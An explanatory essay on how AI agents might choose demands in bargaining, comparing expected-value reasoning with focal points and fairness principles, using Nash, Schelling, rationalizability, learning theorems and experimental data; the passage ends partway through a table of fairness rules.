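# How an AI agent should choose its demands in bargaining: focal points and fairness, or expected value

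## The bargaining problem and the two ways to choose a demand

In a bargaining problem, several agreements would leave every party better off than no agreement, but the parties rank those agreements differently. A buyer and a seller may both want a house sale to go through but want very different prices. Much of the theory comes from work in the 1950s by the mathematician John Nash and the economist Thomas Schelling. It now applies to AI agents too. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, increasingly act as autonomous decision-makers in markets.

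A bargaining agent has to decide how much to demand. It can look for the division that is fair, or that stands out as the obvious one, on grounds the other side could apply equally well. Or it can estimate what the other side will probably do and make the demand with the highest expected value given that estimate. The two methods often lead to the same demand, but when they differ, the choice of method can determine whether the two sides reach a deal.

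Most of the difficulty appears in a small game in which two agents, Alice and Bob, divide 100 units of something they both want. Each writes down a claim without seeing the other's. If the claims add up to 100 or less, each agent gets exactly what it claimed. If they add up to more than 100, both get 0. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, tried this game on an informal sample of people, with dollars as the units, and 36 out of 40 claimed $50. (Two of the others claimed $49 and $49.99.) People seem to find the game easy, but it is hard to explain why they should, or to say whether two arbitrary agents would do as well.

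An agent's *demand* is the share it insists on, and two demands are *incompatible* when no division satisfies both. The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Here Alice and Bob would each get 0, while in a lawsuit it might be the expected result of a trial minus legal fees. The *Pareto frontier* consists of the outcomes from which neither party can gain without the other losing. In this game, those are the divisions that use up all 100 units, such as 60–40. A 50–30 division is not on the frontier because Bob could get 20 more units without Alice losing any.

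The assumption that a clash destroys everything is extreme. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026), DiGiovanni has each agent report what it will do if the demands conflict, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a fight. A reader who commented on the paper sketched a milder clash, in which both sides demand 51 of 100 units. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49, plus half a unit more for every unit by which its own share falls short of 51. Each side's final share *x* then satisfies *x* = 49 − (51 − *x*)/2, which gives *x* = 47, so the pair loses 6 units instead of all 100. The all-or-nothing rule keeps the arithmetic simple and is closest to the disputes people worry about most, where the fallback is open conflict.

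### Why the rules do not pick a division

The usual tool for predicting play in a game is the *Nash equilibrium*. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, defines it as a prediction of every player's strategy in which each strategy is a best response to those predicted for the others. The concept is appealing because if everyone believed any other prediction, at least one player would have a reason to do something else.

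Suppose the prediction is that Alice demands 70 and Bob demands 30. If Alice lowers her demand to 69, she gets one unit less. If she raises it to 71, the total passes 100 and she gets 0. Bob can't gain by changing his demand either, so 70–30 is a Nash equilibrium. The same argument works for 50–50, 1–99 and every other pair of demands that adds up to 100, so there are 101 such equilibria if demands must be whole numbers. Both agents demanding 100 is also an equilibrium, because each gets 0 and neither can improve on that by changing only its own demand. The table gives the payoffs for three possible demands, with Alice's payoff listed first.

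| | Bob demands 30 | Bob demands 50 | Bob demands 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice demands 30 | 30, 30 | 30, 50 | 30, 70 |
| Alice demands 50 | 50, 30 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| Alice demands 70 | 70, 30 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Crawford (2013) concludes in *Behavioural Economics*, a set of lecture slides, that equilibrium does not help players choose among the efficient agreements, and that their beliefs about each other become the main influence on the outcome. Schelling (1956) had already described the same problem without mathematics in *An Essay on Bargaining*. He wrote that "there is no resting place", because whatever outcome the parties consider, at least one of them would have settled for less to avoid a breakdown, and the other knows it.

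Real people sometimes fail to agree. Crawford reviews experiments by Alvin Roth and collaborators in which pairs of subjects divided 100 lottery tickets. Each subject's share of the tickets was their chance of winning a prize, typically $5 for one member of the pair and $20 for the other. The subjects could exchange messages and make binding proposals until a deadline, and got nothing if they had not agreed by then. These conditions are about as favourable as bargainers can hope for, yet disagreement rates ranged from 8 to 33 percent. Disagreement was most common when it was not public knowledge who knew what, or when both subjects knew enough to apply more than one idea of equal sharing. Somebody who knows both prizes can argue for 50 tickets each, or for 80 tickets to the $5 player and 20 to the $20 player, which gives both an expected $4. Roth proposed a model in which pairs disagree because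 they miscoordinate between such norms. It came close to the observed rates, though a later and larger experiment found that it did not fully explain how they varied.

### Problems that look similar

The bargaining problem differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known game about failures to cooperate, and a solution to one may not solve the other. In Myerson's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players can each be friendly or aggressive. If both are friendly, each gets 3, and if both are aggressive, each gets 2. An aggressive player facing a friendly one gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Each player gets more by being aggressive, whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 0), so both end up with 2 although both would prefer 3.

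The players here need a *commitment*, a step that binds an agent's later behaviour. A commitment is credible if the other party can verify it. Suppose each player can commit to being friendly if and only if the other has made the same commitment. A player who declines then gets 2 instead of 3, so neither declines. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* contains a more general theorem of this kind, covering devices such as contracts that make payments depend on what the players do. Even if the players don't care about each other, such devices can secure any outcome that every player strictly prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the game, and can do so in an equilibrium that doesn't rely on threats nobody would carry out.

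In the 100-unit example, Alice and Bob both prefer 50–50 to the equilibrium in which each demands everything and gets 0. They also both prefer 70–30, 30–70, and every other split that gives each of them something to that equilibrium. The theorem covers all these splits equally, so it doesn't help choose among them. In a *collective-action problem* such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the parties agree on the outcome they want but lack a way to reach it together. Alice and Bob could have every contract and commitment device available and still disagree about which split to write into the contract. Worse, each can use a commitment device to insist on the split it prefers.

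Two other games recur in the literature because they isolate parts of the bargaining problem. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each would most like the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. Myerson describes a similar game in which two people can claim the same property. A lone claimant gets 9, anyone who defers gets 0, and if both claim, each loses 1. It is an equilibrium for either person to claim while the other defers. There is also an equilibrium in which each claims with probability 9/10. In that equilibrium, both claim 81 percent of the time, and each gets an average of 0, the same as from always deferring.

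In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder that cares only about its own share has no reason to reject even a tiny offer, so the standard prediction, as Crawford explains, is that the proposer takes the whole surplus. The prediction changes if the responder can make a threat to refuse believable.

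### What is particular to AI agents

People have long looked for ways to bind themselves to a demand. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. Any price above $16,000 would then cost him more than $21,000 in all, so he will walk away, and a seller who has seen the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale. Human commitments of this kind tend to be unreliable, though, because the seller can look up the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet. Schelling also gives the example of sending a representative with rigid instructions, which works only if the other side can see the instructions and see that they are hard to change.

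AI agents might do much better. DiGiovanni suggests that they could use finetuning (further training of an existing model) to change their own goals, and interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings, to let others verify a commitment. They could also bargain through *programs*, procedures that set an agent's demands based partly on information about the other agent's procedure. In one deliberately simple example, Alice's program demands all of the resource if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if Bob disagrees. Because the programs are readable, Bob can check that Alice will settle for half, but Alice's program will take everything if it can see that his would give in. When both agents can bind themselves, each may gain by doing so before learning what the other has done, which the literature calls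 a commitment race.

AIs might develop these capabilities, and the model is simpler than any real negotiation would be. It assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. Only two agents meet at a time, which leaves out reputation. DiGiovanni does not expect weaker commitments or private information to change much about which remedies for conflict look most promising, but this is a judgement rather than a result.

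AI agents would also often bargain on someone else's behalf, sometimes with a lot at stake. One of DiGiovanni's examples is the allocation of computing power among stakeholders, which is quite like dividing 100 units. Another is what goes in the model spec, the document that sets out how an AI should behave, for a successor that two parties train jointly. This is much less like dividing units, but a concession to one side's values can still be a loss by the other's. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a post about how transparent agents might avoid the worst failures, lists great power conflicts and "AI flash wars" among the possible results of a breakdown in high-stakes negotiations.

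### Two ways to choose

Suppose Alice assigns an 80 percent probability to Bob demanding 30 and a 20 percent probability to him demanding 50. These probabilities are her *credences*. If she demands 50, she is certain to get 50. If she demands 70, she has an 80 percent chance of getting 70 and otherwise gets nothing, so she gets 56 on average. No other demand has a higher average, so 70 is her *expected-value demand*.

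The argument for making the expected-value demand is that Alice expects every alternative to do worse, and that Bob's choice is one more thing about the world that she is unsure of. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, applied this personal view of probability to game theory. According to *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (1998), they advised players to maximise expected utility given their own probabilities for the other players' moves. DiGiovanni, in *Taboo “equilibrium”*, quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker as saying that the acts of other agents, like natural disasters, are "just facts about an uncertain world". On this view, fairness should affect Alice's demand only as evidence about what Bob will do. If she expects him to insist on half, for example, her expected-value demand is half.

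The opposing case starts from the fact that Bob, unlike a natural disaster, chooses his demand by thinking about Alice's. Trying to outguess him leads to guesses about guesses with no obvious end. Schelling argued that in games like this one, neither player gains by outsmarting the other, because each loses unless it does what the other expects. They need a *focal point*, an outcome that each expects the other to find salient, or a *fairness principle*, a rule that treats the parties alike whoever they are. In the 100-unit game, such a rule must give both agents the same number *x*, and only *x* = 50 avoids both a clash and waste. If both agents follow the rule, their demands never clash, and neither needs any opinion about the other's psychology beyond the belief that the other follows it too. *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, a published reply to Kadane and Larkey,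 made a related objection, though it defended game theory's standard solution concepts rather than fairness. It argued that rejecting those concepts discards the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be.

Alice's demand of 70 was right *ex ante*, given what she knew when she chose it. If Bob in fact demands 50, it was a mistake *ex post*, because each of them lost 50 units as a result. Both judgments can be correct, so the fact that conflict is wasteful does not prove that sensible agents will avoid it.

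The method that does better for one agent, given who it happens to meet, may not be the one that does better when many agents adopt it. If Bob demands 30, Alice's method earns her 70, while the fair demand would have earned her 50. But if Bob uses the same method with the same credences about her, both demand 70 and get 0, while two agents who ask for the fair share get 50 each. A developer whose model will bargain in thousands of copies has reason to care about both cases. Fair demands can also conflict, because two impartial rules can give incompatible answers when the parties differ in some relevant way, as the $5 and $20 players did.

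A defender of expected value would reply that Alice's credences were the problem, and that she should have given more weight to the chance that Bob reasons as she does. That may be right, but it leaves open how much more weight she should have given it. Kadane and Larkey held that no Bayesian standard prescribes how a player should arrive at probabilities for the other players' choices.

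## Choosing the demand with the highest expected value

Wherever Alice's credences come from, turning them into a demand is arithmetic. She lists the demands that Bob might make and gives each one a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. For any demand *x* of her own, she adds up the probabilities of all the demands by Bob that leave at least *x* for her. The total, *p*(*x*), is the chance that her demand is compatible with his. If *d* is her disagreement payoff, the expected value of demanding *x* is

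*V*(*x*) = *x* · *p*(*x*) + *d* · (1 − *p*(*x*))

and she makes the demand for which *V* is highest.

If Bob will demand 30, 50 or 70, Alice has only three demands worth considering. A demand of 60, for example, fails against the same demands as 70 does, and earns less when it succeeds. The table gives the expected value of each demand for two sets of credences, with a disagreement payoff of 0.

| Credence that Bob demands 30, 50, 70 | Value of demanding 30 | Value of demanding 50 | Value of demanding 70 |
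|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 30 | 45 | 28 |
| 0.7, 0.25, 0.05 | 30 | 47.5 | 49 |

A demand of 30 always succeeds. A demand of 50 fails only if Bob demands 70, so in the top row it is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45. A demand of 70 succeeds only if he demands 30, so it is worth 0.4 × 70 = 28 in the top row and 0.7 × 70 = 49 in the bottom row. Alice should therefore demand 50 with the top row's credences and 70 with the bottom row's.

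If Bob has the bottom-row credences about Alice, he does the same calculation and also demands 70, so both get nothing. Each thought there was only a 5 percent chance that the other would demand 70. For each of them, demanding 70 had an expected value of 49, only 1.5 units more than the demand they passed up.

The two demands are close in expected value but very different in risk. Alice estimates a 30 percent chance of a clash if she demands 70 and a 5 percent chance if she demands 50. She cares about clashes only insofar as they affect her own payoff, but bystanders who would suffer from a fight, or a developer who answers for what the agent does, might give up 1.5 units of expected value to make one less likely. Her choice is also sensitive to small changes in her estimates. If she still thinks there is a 5 percent chance that Bob demands 70 but lowers the chance that he demands 30 from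 70 to 67 percent, her best demand drops from 70 to 50.

Better-calibrated credences wouldn't eliminate the conflicts. Suppose Alice meets 100 different Bobs, of whom exactly 70 demand 30, 25 demand 50 and 5 demand 70. Her credences are accurate for this population, and demanding 70 earns her the most on average, but she still ends up in conflict with 30 of the Bobs.

The calculation assumes that the numbers measure how much Alice values each outcome, which may not be proportional to the amount she receives. If the numbers are dollars and she values money in proportion to its square root, then with the same credences, demanding 50 has an expected value of 6.72 and demanding 70 has an expected value of 5.86, so she demands half. The general approach doesn't depend on this exact formula either. When DiGiovanni writes of an agent doing what it expects to be best, he means to include other ways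 of weighing outcomes by their value and likelihood.

### When disagreement is worse than nothing

If bargaining fails and a fight follows, the disagreement payoff *d* may be well below 0. With the credences 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, demanding 70 has an expected value of 49 + 0.3*d*, and demanding 50 has an expected value of 47.5 + 0.05*d*. Each unit of damage from a fight therefore lowers the expected value of demanding 70 by six times as much as that of demanding 50.

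| Disagreement payoff | Value of demanding 30 | Value of demanding 50 | Value of demanding 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 47.5 | 49 |
| −6 | 30 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| −50 | 30 | 45 | 34 |
| −400 | 30 | 27.5 | −71 |

A loss of 6 units is enough to remove the advantage of demanding 70. More generally, let *r* be the probability that Bob demands 30, given that he demands either 30 or 50. Demanding 70 beats demanding 50 only if *r* is greater than (50 − *d*)/(70 − *d*). That threshold is about 71 percent when *d* is 0, 83 percent when it is −50, and 98 percent when it is −1,000.

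So the prospect of a destructive fight makes an expected-value agent more careful, but this safeguard has two limitations. The first is that it depends on how much the agent doubts its prediction of the other side's demand. A confident agent can take an enormous risk even if it calculates correctly. If Alice is 99 percent sure that Bob will demand 30 and gives the remaining 1 percent to his demanding 50, she will demand 70 unless she would lose more than 1,930 units from disagreement.

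A careful agent may also concede more than it needs to. Once *d* falls below −350 in the example, Alice's best demand is 30. If Bob reasons the same way from the same credences, he also demands 30, and they leave 40 units unclaimed. If he predicts that she will demand 30, he can take 70 at no risk.

### Fair offers from a proposer who only wants money

An expected-value agent need not be greedy. To choose a take-it-or-leave-it offer in the ultimatum game, the proposer needs to know only how likely the responder is to accept each possible offer. Researchers have measured these probabilities many times with human subjects.

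Calvillo and Burgeno (2015), in *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*, showed 306 students at a Californian university 20 offers each. There were four offers at every whole-dollar value from $1 to $5, out of a pot of $10. The students believed that the offers came from earlier participants, and the experimenters promised to pay a random subset of them according to their decisions. The students also took a test made up of questions with a tempting wrong answer. (A bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.)

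In *Ultimatum Game*, a wiki article last updated in 2016, Yudkowsky used the acceptance rates to calculate a proposer's average earnings from each offer. He did this for all the students and again for the high scorers on the test. The high scorers' figures are approximate because he read their acceptance rates off a graph.

| Offer | Acceptance, all students | Proposer's average gain | Acceptance, high scorers | Proposer's average gain |
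|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | 99% | $4.95 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | 92% | $5.52 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 51% | $3.57 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 33% | $2.64 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 26% | $2.34 |

A proposer who faces the whole group and wants only money should offer half. The advantage over offering $4 is only 6 cents, which is too small to mean much because the acceptance rate for $4 has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, worth about 12 cents to the proposer. But offering $3 or less is clearly a mistake. According to Yudkowsky, 85 percent of human proposers offer at least $4, so most of them make one of the two best offers in the table, whatever their reasons.

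The proposer in this calculation places no value on fairness, so it treats people fairly only to the extent that they would refuse anything less. It offers half because more than half of responders turn down $3. If everyone accepted any positive amount, the same calculation would tell it to offer $1 and keep $9. It also offers less to people who are more willing to accept a low offer, so its best offer to the high scorers is $4. The link between test scores and acceptance was weak in Calvillo and Burgeno's data (a correlation of 0.14), but other research has found it too. *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making* (De Neys, Novitskiy and colleagues, 2011) reported a correlation of 0.27 between unfair offers accepted and scores on a shorter version of the test. *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, a review of this research, also links higher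 cognitive ability to accepting low offers.

Acceptance rates vary a good deal with the setting. When Calvillo and Burgeno presented students with a single offer of $2 out of $10, 54 percent accepted it. In a later experiment with the same pool of students, $2 was one of 20 offers of different sizes, and the acceptance rate was half as high. De Neys and colleagues offered 403 psychology students at Leuven a mixture of equal and unequal splits of €10, and only 17 percent accepted €2. Offering 2 has an expected value to the proposer of 4.34 at the highest of these rates and 1.36 at the lowest.

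Stakes matter too. In a large internet experiment, Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008) paid some subjects in cash and others in lottery tickets for several large prizes, to imitate a high-stakes negotiation. Those playing for tickets rejected unfair offers less often. So even in a game this heavily studied, a proposer has to judge which experiment its own situation most resembles.

### What rationality leaves open

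Two AI agents dividing something important for the first time won't have a table of acceptance rates. Alice might hope to predict Bob's demand by reasoning alone. She knows that he is rational, so she could work out what a rational agent would demand in his position and choose her own demand accordingly.

Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, rejected this argument because it works only if Bob has a single rational choice. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, he objects that people had assumed this without deriving it from any principle of rationality. If Bob could reasonably do several things, Alice may expect the wrong one, and the demand that is best given her expectation will be a bad response to what he does.

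Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, reached the same view independently in the same issue of *Econometrica*. He assumes that each agent assigns its own probabilities to the other's choices and does what is best given those probabilities. He also assumes that this is common knowledge, which means that both agents know it, both know that they both know it, and so on. A strategy is *rationalizable* if an agent can justify it under these assumptions. It has to be a best response to some beliefs about the other agent's choice. Any choice that those beliefs treat as possible has to be a best response to some beliefs the other agent could hold, and so on without end.

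An endless chain of justifications sounds like a demanding requirement, but Bernheim shows that a short loop can supply one. Applied to the 100-unit game, it goes like this:

1. Alice demands 70 because she expects Bob to demand 30.
2. She expects him to demand 30 because she thinks he expects her to demand 70.
3. She thinks he expects this because he believes that she expects him to demand 30, which returns to the first step.

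Bob can go through the same loop with the names swapped and demand 70 as well. They both get nothing because each is wrong about what the other expects, even though each has reasoned correctly and considers the other perfectly rational. The loop works for any two demands that add up to 100, so all 101 whole-number demands are rationalizable. Pearce also proposed a stronger requirement for players who are cautious as well as rational. If a cautious player is one that never rules out any demand the other might still make, the requirement eliminates demands of 0 and 100 and leaves the other 99.

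Agents can clash even if their credences are accurate as well as internally consistent. If both are certain that the other will demand 50, both demand 50 and both are right. But suppose each agent chooses at random, demanding 30 with probability 15/35, 50 with probability 6/35 and 70 with probability 14/35, and each knows that the other does so. Demanding 30 always succeeds, demanding 50 succeeds with probability 21/35, and demanding 70 succeeds with probability 15/35. All three demands therefore have an expected value of 30, and neither agent can do better by changing its behaviour. They clash about 30 percent of the time, and each averages 30 units, whereas an even split would have given each 50.

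Stalnaker compares other agents' acts to natural disasters in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996). He holds that no special kind of rationality applies when outcomes depend on several agents. Alice just has to predict Bob, though this may be complicated. As Stalnaker points out, an agent has to consider what others might believe about the effects of its choices, and how their possible actions would change its own beliefs. But if rationality permits Bob to make any of 101 demands, Alice needs some further reason to expect one more than another. Whether an opponent will make the conventional choice or try to second-guess it is, according to Bernheim, a question of "psychology, not rationality".

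### Whether experience can supply the credences

Bob's past behaviour is an obvious place to look for that further reason. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved the best-known result supporting this idea. Their players repeat a game infinitely many times. Each begins with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them on the evidence by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for doing so), and does what is best given those beliefs. For two players, Kalai and Lehrer state the main condition as a *grain of truth*, which means that each player must give a probability above zero to the strategy the other is really using. The players then eventually predict each other accurately and play a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

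An agent that starts out nearly certain of a false theory about its opponent can still learn to make the best demand, as long as it gives the truth some probability. Suppose Alice and Bob repeatedly divide 100 units, and Bob always demands 50. Alice is 99 percent confident that he chooses afresh each time, demanding 30, 50 or 70 with probabilities of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. She gives the remaining 1 percent to the possibility that he always demands 50. If she maximises her expected payoff one round at a time, she begins by demanding 70, which clashes with Bob's demand. Seeing him demand 50 raises her confidence that he always does so from 1 percent to about 4 percent. This is enough to make her demand 50 in the next round, because demanding 70 had only a slightly higher expected payoff than demanding 50. After five rounds, she is 91 percent confident that he always demands 50.

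If Alice had instead started by assigning zero probability to Bob always demanding 50, no evidence could have changed that, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. She would have kept demanding 70 and getting nothing forever. *Fixed points in mortal population games*, a post that discusses the theorem, describes the grain-of-truth condition as very strict. The condition is hard to meet because a strategy in a repeated game can depend on everything that has happened so far, so there are endless possible strategies, and Bob's may depend on his own changing beliefs about Alice.

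The later paper *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* avoids the condition, since its players need no prior knowledge of their opponents' strategies or payoffs. Each player adopts a hypothesis, tests it frequently against the opponents' recent actions, and replaces it when it fails. Play then stays close to an equilibrium of the repeated game nearly all the time. This strengthens the case for learning, but the game must still be repeated forever.

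Even where such a theorem applies, learning can make beliefs accurate without making the outcome good or fair. Bernheim had argued years earlier that a repeated game is a new game, whose equilibria need not be equilibria of the original one. But some equilibria of the original game remain equilibria when it is repeated, including the one in which both agents demand 100. If both demand 100 in every round, each predicts the other's demand perfectly and gets nothing.

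In reply to Kalai and Lehrer, DiGiovanni thinks that in the situations where powerful AIs might bargain, Bob's record is consistent with many different forecasts of what he will do in this particular negotiation, even if Alice puts sensible constraints on her prior beliefs. Bob based his past decisions on what he then believed about how others reason, and he has presumably revised those beliefs since. He may also have made those decisions when much less was at stake, or when laws and institutions limited what either side could do. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of mismatch between past data and new circumstances *distributional shift*.

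Suppose Bob demanded 30 in 70 of his last 100 small deals, 50 in 25 of them and 70 in the other 5. If Alice assumes that he will behave the same way in a much larger deal, she demands 70. But she might suspect that he was easygoing only because the deals were small, and so assign probabilities of 0.5 to his demanding 30, 0.4 to 50 and 0.1 to 70. Demanding 70 then has an expected value of 35 and demanding 50 has an expected value of 45, so she demands 50. She could also argue from Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz's experiment that high stakes make people more accommodating, which would favour demanding 70 again. Bob's record is consistent with all of these forecasts because it contains no large deals.

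The strength of this reply depends on the kind of bargaining. Two purchasing agents that trade every day under stable conditions come fairly close to what the learning theorems assume, and an early clash loses them only one small sale, so Alice can reasonably rely on Bob's record. In a one-off negotiation over something irreplaceable, Alice may learn about Bob only through a clash, with no later negotiation in which to use what she learned. Pearce had such cases in mind when he wrote about situations without precedents, and his example was nuclear war between superpowers. For these cases, DiGiovanni's reply seems right, although it is an argument about what evidence the agents would have, and nobody has tested it on agents with the abilities he describes.

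He disputes the assumption that advanced agents will form beliefs accurate enough to avoid incompatible demands, but he does not conclude that agents should stop choosing by expected consequences. He recommends treating agents as individuals deciding under uncertainty, then asking which beliefs they would plausibly hold and why. Selection pressures that favour certain beliefs or strategies might narrow the possibilities, and so might whatever makes some demands focal.

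## Choosing a demand by focal point or fairness principle

Schelling explained focal points with a puzzle that involves no conflict. Two people parachute down and land some distance apart. Each has a map and knows the other has one, but they can't communicate, and they must meet quickly to be rescued. Neither can simply predict where the other will go, because each will go wherever they expect the other to go. They need a place where each expects the other to expect them to go. On one of the maps Schelling tried, 7 out of 8 people chose the bridge.

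An agent that follows this method looks through everything both sides can observe for an option that differs from the rest in a way the other side will also notice. The option has to be unique as well as prominent. When people chose where to meet on a map with one house and many crossroads, the 11 who chose the house all met, while the 4 who chose a crossroads picked four different ones. Which clues work also depends on the people or agents involved. Schelling remarks that only someone who knows mathematics well would expect to meet a partner at the centre of gravity of an irregular area, and an AI agent's expectations have to be found by testing.

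Focal points still help when the parties want different outcomes. In another of Schelling's games, players A and B each choose heads or tails without communicating. Matching on heads pays A $3 and B $2, matching on tails pays A $2 and B $3, and a mismatch pays nothing. Heads is the more obvious choice, and 16 of 22 As and 15 of 22 Bs chose it, so most of the Bs were willing to take the smaller prize. If every A played every B, they would match 58 percent of the time and earn an average of $2.91 per pair, compared with $2.50 if everyone chose at random. But the whole gain would go to the As, who would average $1.66, while the Bs would average $1.25, the same as from choosing at random.

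A focal outcome can therefore be lopsided, and describing the problem differently can change it. Schelling asked people with incomes of $100 and $150 to cover a $25 tax bill without communicating, under rules that made this equivalent to dividing $25. Twelve of 16 chose to pay in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most people chose an even split. Schelling thought a skilled bargainer gets the problem described so that a favourable outcome is obvious, or adds enough detail to obscure an unfavourable one. Speaking first can also create a focal point. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) describes an experiment, much like the heads-or-tails game, in which one player could send a single non-binding message. The players ended up at the sender's preferred outcome 96 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent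 when nobody could send a message.

### Why following a focal point might be rational

One explanation is that salience is evidence of what the other player will choose. B gets $2 if both choose heads and $3 if both choose tails, so B should choose heads if B is more than 60 percent confident that A will. In Schelling's sample, 73 percent of the As chose heads, and he notes that heads was the best answer for each side given what the other side did. On this account, looking for focal points is part of working out the expected-value demand, because it gives Alice credences about Bob's choice that she couldn't get just from knowing he is rational.

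The credences still need support from facts about how agents behave. Bernheim's loops of mutual expectation exist for every division of the 100 units, and the loop for the salient division is no more rational than the others. If Alice has little evidence that agents like Bob choose salient outcomes, her expected-value demand may still be 70, however obvious the even split is.

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed a different explanation, *team reasoning*. A player who reasons this way asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?", works out which combination of choices is best for the group, and does its part. Suppose two players get $2 each if both choose High, $1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently. High seems obviously right, and a team reasoner chooses it without predicting the other player, because the pair can't do better.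 A player looking for its own best reply has to make that prediction, and would choose Low if it were more than two-thirds sure that the other would. In the heads-or-tails game, the pair earns $5 by matching on either side of the coin, but heads is easier to find without communicating. A team reasoner in B's position therefore chooses heads and accepts $2.

The two explanations lead to different choices when B has doubts about A. If B thinks A is equally likely to choose heads or tails, B's expected payoff is $1 from heads and $1.50 from tails, so an expected-value agent chooses tails. A team reasoner stays with heads as long as it regards A as a member of the same team, and loses money if that is a mistake. Team reasoning also requires a standard for what is best for the group, such as the highest total payoff or the highest payoff for whoever gets less. In a bargaining problem, each party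 has a reason to prefer the standard that gives it more.

Isoni and colleagues name team reasoning and *level-k* reasoning as the two leading explanations of how people find focal points, and suggest that people use both, depending on the game. In level-k reasoning, each player assumes that the other reasons one step less than it does, then chooses the best reply to what the other would do.

### How unequal payoffs weaken focal points

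Experiments after the heads-or-tails ones show that even a slight conflict of interest can undermine a focal point. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) asked people to imagine trying to meet a student at either the Sears Tower in Chicago or the less famous AT&T Building across the street. When meeting at either building paid both players $100, 90 percent of 60 people chose the Sears Tower. In another version, one player would get $101 instead of $100 for meeting at the Sears Tower, and the other would get $101 instead of $100 for meeting at the AT&T Building. Only 60 percent of 99 people then chose the Sears Tower. Two people drawn at random would meet 82 percent of the time in the first version, but at most slightly more than half the time in the second.

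Those payoffs were imaginary, but a game with real money gave similar results. Crawford and colleagues asked members of a class to choose X or Y, with a prize if they matched an anonymous partner. When every match paid both players $5, 76 percent chose X, which would produce a match 64 percent of the time. The researchers then gave one player a bonus for matching on X and the other player an equal bonus for matching on Y. The matching rate fell below the 50 percent that coin tosses would produce: it was 38 percent with a bonus of 10 cents, 46 percent with a bonus of $1, and 47 percent with a bonus of $5.

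How people failed to match depended on the bonus. When it was 10 cents, the players who would earn more from X chose it less often than their partners did, as if each side were giving way to the other. When it was $1 or $5, most players on both sides chose the letter that paid them more. Crawford and colleagues think level-k reasoning could explain this change. Larger prizes don't seem to fix the problem. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that they made people more likely to coordinate on the salient label when the payoffs were equal, but made no difference when they were unequal.

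Focal points work somewhat better when the game resembles bargaining. In a 2013 experiment described by Isoni and colleagues, two players saw a board with two valuable discs and a base for each player. Each chose what to claim without seeing the other's choice, and both got nothing if they claimed the same disc. In some games, each player had one disc closer to their own base, which suggested who should take which. In others, the positions gave no hint. The table shows the players' expected combined earnings as a share of the total available.

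| Values of the two discs | With the closeness cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

The cue added 38 percentage points when the discs were equally valuable but only 2 when one was worth ten times as much as the other. The smaller effect could be because people dislike unequal earnings or because they want different discs. To separate these explanations, Isoni and colleagues designed a game in which one player earned more than the other by the same amount wherever they met, so they had no reason to disagree about where to meet. Conflict of interest was the main obstacle, because people coordinated better in this game than when they wanted different outcomes, even when one player got 17 and the other got 4. They still coordinated less well than with equal payoffs.

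Communication changes which clues matter. In a 2014 version of the disc game, players had 90 seconds to make proposals and counterproposals. They rarely left a disc unclaimed, and they looked for the most equal division that used every disc. Closeness affected only who got the larger share when several divisions tied on both counts. Most AI agents that bargain will probably be able to exchange messages too, so spatial clues such as rivers and bridges may be less useful to them than clues in the payoffs.

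### Computing a fair share

An agent that uses a fairness principle calculates its demand instead of searching for clues. It lists the possible agreements, estimates what each would be worth to both parties, and subtracts what each party would get at the disagreement point. It then applies a rule to these gains and demands the share that the rule gives it. It needs no credences about the other side's demand, but it needs to know what the other side values.

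Suppose Alice's and Bob's payoffs can total at most 100 and Bob's payoff can't exceed 50, perhaps because he has no use for more. Both get 0 if they disagree. Let *a* be Alice's gain and *b* be Bob's. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) sets out the four rules in the table.

| Principle | Agreement it selects | Payoffs for Alice and Bob |
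|---|---|---|
| Nash | The one with the highest product *a* · *b* | 50, 50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | The one on the Pareto frontier where *a*/*b* equals Alice's highest possible gain divided by Bob's | 66.7, 33.3 |
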